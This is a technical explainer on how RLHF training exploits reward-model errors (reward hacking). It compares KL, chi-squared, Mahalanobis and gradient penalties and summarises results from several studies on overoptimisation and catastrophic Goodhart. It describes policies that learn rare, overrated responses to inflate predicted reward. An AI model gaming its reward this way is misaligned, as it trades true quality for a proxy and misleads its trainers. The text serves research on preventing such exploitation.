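The KL and chi-squared divergences are both related to the distances used for vectors. If the outputs were normally distributed vectors and training only shifted their mean by a Mahalanobis distance of $r$, the KL divergence would be $r^2/2$ and the chi-squared divergence would be $e^{r^2}-1$. For $r = 3$, these are 4.5 and about 8,100.

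The two differ most for rare outputs. Suppose that the original model gives a certain response with probability one in a million, and training raises this to 0.01 while scaling down all other responses equally. The KL divergence is

$$0.01\ln\frac{0.01}{10^{-6}} + 0.99\ln\frac{0.99}{1-10^{-6}} \approx 0.092 - 0.010 = 0.082$$

The chi-squared divergence is $0.01^2/10^{-6} + 0.99^2 - 1$, or about 100. The response has become 10,000 times as common, but it adds only about 0.09 to the KL divergence, because its term there is the logarithm of this ratio, 9.2, multiplied by 0.01.

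### Rare outputs with very large errors

If the reward model overrates that response by 100 points, giving it 1% of the time raises the average reward by 1 point while adding only 0.082 nats of KL divergence. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove that such exploits can require arbitrarily little divergence if the rewards of the original model's outputs are heavy-tailed, meaning that the probability of a very high reward falls more slowly than any exponential function of its size. Errors in the reward model can make its rewards heavy-tailed even if the true rewards are not.

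To see why, suppose that the original model gives a response overrated by $s$ points with probability $1/s^3$, and that training raises this probability to $1/s$. The average reward rises by about 1 point whatever $s$ is. The last column shows the KL divergence if the original probability were $e^{-s}$ instead, which isn't heavy-tailed.

| Error ($s$) | Original probability | New probability | KL divergence | Chi-squared divergence | KL divergence with light tail |
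|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10⁻⁶ | 0.01 | 0.082 | 100 | 0.94 |
| 1,000 | 10⁻⁹ | 0.001 | 0.013 | 1,000 | 0.99 |
| 10,000 | 10⁻¹² | 0.0001 | 0.0017 | 10,000 | 1.00 |

With the heavy tail, the KL divergence shrinks towards zero as the search moves to rarer responses with larger errors, so no penalty weight $\beta$ is large enough to cancel the gain from exploiting those errors. With the light tail, the KL divergence approaches 1 nat, and the penalty exceeds the gain in every row of the table for any $\beta$ above about 1.06.

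Kwa and colleagues call the result catastrophic Goodhart, because the predicted reward can be enormous while the true reward is no better than before training. They also prove that the best policy's true reward grows without limit as the penalty weight falls towards zero, provided that the errors are light-tailed and independent of the true reward, and that the true reward has no upper limit.

Independence is a strong condition, and an example in the paper shows why it matters. Suppose true rewards follow a standard normal distribution, and the reward model is exact except for responses with a true reward between −1 and 1, where it adds normal noise with a variance of 4. The errors are light-tailed and average zero at every level of true reward. But the highest scores come almost entirely from responses in that middle range with large positive noise, so selecting for them brings the average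 true reward back to zero.

### Are real reward errors heavy-tailed?

Kwa and colleagues tested two open reward models. They scored 30,000 sequences of random tokens with each model, and also used one of them, Starling 7B, to score 16,000 sequences written by a language model. The score distributions mostly looked close to normal, but Starling's scores for random tokens were ambiguous and could have had either a light or a heavy tail.

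Sampling rarely reaches the far tail, so they also ran an adversarial search for token sequences that Starling scores highly. The best one raised the score by less than 3 points, and a language model would produce it with a probability of only about $e^{-1340}$. Training a model to produce it 1% of the time would add 13.4 nats of KL divergence and raise the average reward by less than 0.03, so the KL penalty works well against this kind of gibberish. A response that is rare, but not nearly this improbable, and has a huge reward error would be more dangerous.

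The tests don't settle the question for other reward models, and a stronger search might have found larger errors. The theorem shows only that exploits with a small distance penalty exist, so even with heavy tails, ordinary training might never find them. A developer can also prevent them by capping the reward, but Kwa and colleagues note that a cap distorts the goal if real outcomes are heavy-tailed. For example, capped rewards would give a trading system no incentive to prefer a large loss to a ruinous one.

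### The case for a chi-squared penalty

The chi-squared divergence $\chi^2$ limits how much any quantity's average can change. If a quantity has standard deviation $\sigma$ over the original outputs, training can raise its average by at most $\sigma\sqrt{\chi^2}$. In the first row of the table, an error of 100 with probability one in a million has a standard deviation of 0.1. The square root of the divergence is 10, so the limit is 1 point, which equals the gain from the exploit.

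Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, use this property to guarantee an improvement in true reward. Suppose that predicted and true rewards have a correlation of $c$ over the original model's outputs. If training raises the average predicted reward by $\hat\Delta$ standard deviations, the average true reward rises by at least

$$\frac{1}{c}\left(\hat\Delta - \sqrt{(1-c^2)\,\chi^2}\right)$$

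standard deviations. The reason is that the predicted reward splits into $c$ times the true reward and an uncorrelated remainder with a standard deviation of $\sqrt{1-c^2}$. Training can raise the average of the remainder by at most $\sqrt{(1-c^2)\chi^2}$, so anything beyond that must come from the true reward.

If the predicted and true rewards have a correlation of 0.8, raising the predicted reward by one standard deviation at a chi-squared divergence of 1 guarantees a true improvement of 0.5 standard deviations. At a divergence of 4, the same increase no longer guarantees any improvement. Unlike Kwa and colleagues' encouraging result, this guarantee doesn't require independent errors, but it does require rewards with finite variance. If the probability of an error of size $s$ fell only as $s^{-1.5}$, the variance would be infinite and the chi-squared penalty would fail too.

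The choice between a KL penalty and a chi-squared penalty could greatly affect how often a policy exploits a reward model's errors. Suppose that the reward model scores ordinary responses accurately, that their rewards follow a standard normal distribution, and that it overestimates the reward of one response by 100. The original policy gives that response with a probability of one in a million. The best policy under a KL penalty multiplies each response's probability by a factor proportional to $e^{\hat r/\beta}$, where $\hat r$ is the learned reward and $\beta$ is the penalty's weight. With $\beta = 10$, the average reward of ordinary responses rises by about 0.1, but the policy gives the overrated response about 2% of the time. Under a chi-squared penalty with a weight of 5, the average reward of ordinary responses also rises by 0.1, but the overrated response becomes only 11 times as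 common, or about one in 90,000.

Laidlaw and colleagues tested both penalties on chat responses and on four simulated tasks. One task was giving insulin to diabetes patients, with a reward that overemphasised the cost of insulin. The table shows the median true reward for each penalty at its best weight, where higher is better.

| Penalty | Chat responses | Glucose control (thousands) |
|---|---|---|
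| None | 9.16 | −599.0 |
| KL on actions | 16.81 | −73.4 |
| Chi-squared on actions | 16.94 | −74.8 |
| KL on states and actions | same as on actions | −48.9 |
| Chi-squared on states and actions | same as on actions | −47.6 |
| Original policy | 16.37 | −72.6 |

For chat, the chi-squared and KL results differ by 0.13, while the KL results had a standard deviation of 0.27 over five runs. This is little evidence that chi-squared is better, but both penalties prevented the collapse that happened without a penalty. The theory would predict a small difference if the reward model had no very large errors.

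The choice of what the penalty compared mattered much more in the glucose task. Slightly smaller doses barely change the distribution of actions, but over time they move patients far outside the healthy range. A penalty on actions alone therefore gave no improvement over the original policy. Laidlaw and colleagues got much better results by also comparing the glucose levels that patients reached. They expect this difference to matter for language models that act as agents over many steps.

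### When more training makes the output worse

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured how far training can go before it becomes harmful. Collecting enough human judgements would have been too expensive, so a large "gold" reward model stood in for people. They trained smaller reward models on its preferences, optimised language models against those, and checked the results with the gold model. The gold score first rose and then fell, which they call overoptimisation. For reinforcement learning, the change in gold score followed

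$$R(d) = d\,(a - b\ln d), \qquad d = \sqrt{D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0)}$$

where $a$ and $b$ depend on the reward model's size and training data. Taking the square root makes $d$ behave like a distance, since the KL divergence for a shifted normal distribution is half the squared Mahalanobis distance. According to this formula, the score peaks at $d = e^{a/b-1}$, and the whole improvement is gone at 2.7 times that distance, or 7.4 times the KL divergence.

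*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the same formula fits results from methods that learn from human preferences without a separate reward model. But a quadratic function of $d$ fitted about equally well, so the exact shape of the curve is uncertain.

The decline is surprising if reward errors are light-tailed, as they were in Kwa and colleagues' tests. Kwa and colleagues think the most likely explanation is that the errors aren't independent of the true reward. Features that the reward model wrongly scores highly, such as needless length, may also make a response worse.

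### How large should the KL budget be?

A developer can set a limit on the KL divergence, called a KL budget, instead of a penalty weight. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, work out how this budget should depend on the amount of preference data. They assume that the true rewards of possible responses are independent and normally distributed, with standard deviation $\sigma$. With a budget of $K$ nats and $M$ comparisons between responses, they prove that the average true reward can rise by at most

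$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \ln(1+2qM)\}}$$

where $q$ is the share of all responses that are relevant to a given prompt. If the budget is much larger than the logarithm, the data can't support the extra optimisation, and the search may exploit errors instead. If it is much smaller, the developer gives up real improvements. Ten times as much data justifies raising the budget by only about 2.3 nats.

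They tested this with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and reward models of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, trained on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. For each reward model, they generated up to 8,192 responses per prompt, picked the one with the highest predicted reward, and found the number of responses that gave the best gold score. With noise-free preferences, a curve based on $\sqrt{\ln M}$ accounted for 97% to 99% of the variation in that score. A curve based on $\ln M$ fit the smallest reward model's results almost as well (99.0% against 99.2%), so the results clearly show diminishing returns but don't always identify the exact formula.

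These experiments selected from existing responses and didn't train a policy. Like Gao and colleagues' study and the chat test by Laidlaw and colleagues, they also judged responses with a gold model. That model is learned too, so a response counts as a success if it exploits an error that the gold model shares with the reward model being optimised.

### Mahalanobis distance inside a reward model

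Miao, Ding and colleagues (2025) return to penalising individual outputs in *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*. They train a reward model to compress each response into a vector that keeps what predicts human preferences and discards the rest. They then calculate the mean and covariance of these vectors for responses from the original language model. During RLHF, they lower each new response's reward in proportion to its vector's Mahalanobis distance from that mean, with no threshold below which the penalty is zero.

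In this compressed space, responses that exploited the reward model lay much further from the mean than normal ones, across four language models and 15 data sets. Euclidean distance didn't separate the two groups clearly, and neither did the internal vectors of a standard reward model, where outliers were often normal responses. As with out-of-distribution detectors for images, the distance is only useful if the network has kept the features that make an input unusual.

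Miao and colleagues compared the Mahalanobis penalty with a KL penalty and with no penalty, using the same compressed reward model each time. GPT-4 judged which responses were better. The table gives the ranges across four language models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. The remaining comparisons were ties.

| Test prompts | Compared with | Mahalanobis preferred | Alternative preferred |
|---|---|---|---|
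| Helpfulness | No penalty | 26–32% | 19–28% |
| Helpfulness | KL penalty | 51–62% | 13–17% |
| Harmlessness | No penalty | 35–44% | 16–20% |
| Harmlessness | KL penalty | 30–33% | 24–28% |

On helpfulness prompts, the Mahalanobis penalty was only slightly better than no penalty but far better than the KL penalty. The KL penalty must have limited useful changes on these prompts, where the reward model was already hard to exploit. On harmlessness prompts, exploitation was more common, and the Mahalanobis penalty was only slightly better than the KL penalty. GPT-4 also identified the exploitative responses, so any systematic errors it makes would affect both parts of the study.

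### When the original model is a poor anchor

*Wrong the Same Way* (2026) also found that a KL penalty can do harm. It studies training in which an automatic checker accepts some wrong answers. In one setting, training with little or no penalty moved the model towards right answers and reached 97.8% accuracy. Raising the penalty weight to 0.3 reduced accuracy to 82.1%, because the penalty pulled the model back towards its original mix of right and wrong answers. A KL penalty helps only if that mix is better than the one training would otherwise reach.

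One remedy is to periodically replace the original model in the penalty with the current one. Another is to replace the distance penalty with a penalty on large gradients during training, which favours solutions where small changes to the model's parameters have little effect. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) compared these methods on language models with 0.5 to 3 billion parameters. The KL penalty worked fairly well, but the gradient penalty usually did better, especially with weaker reward models. With the strongest reward model, which was exploited less often, periodically replacing the original model worked slightly better.
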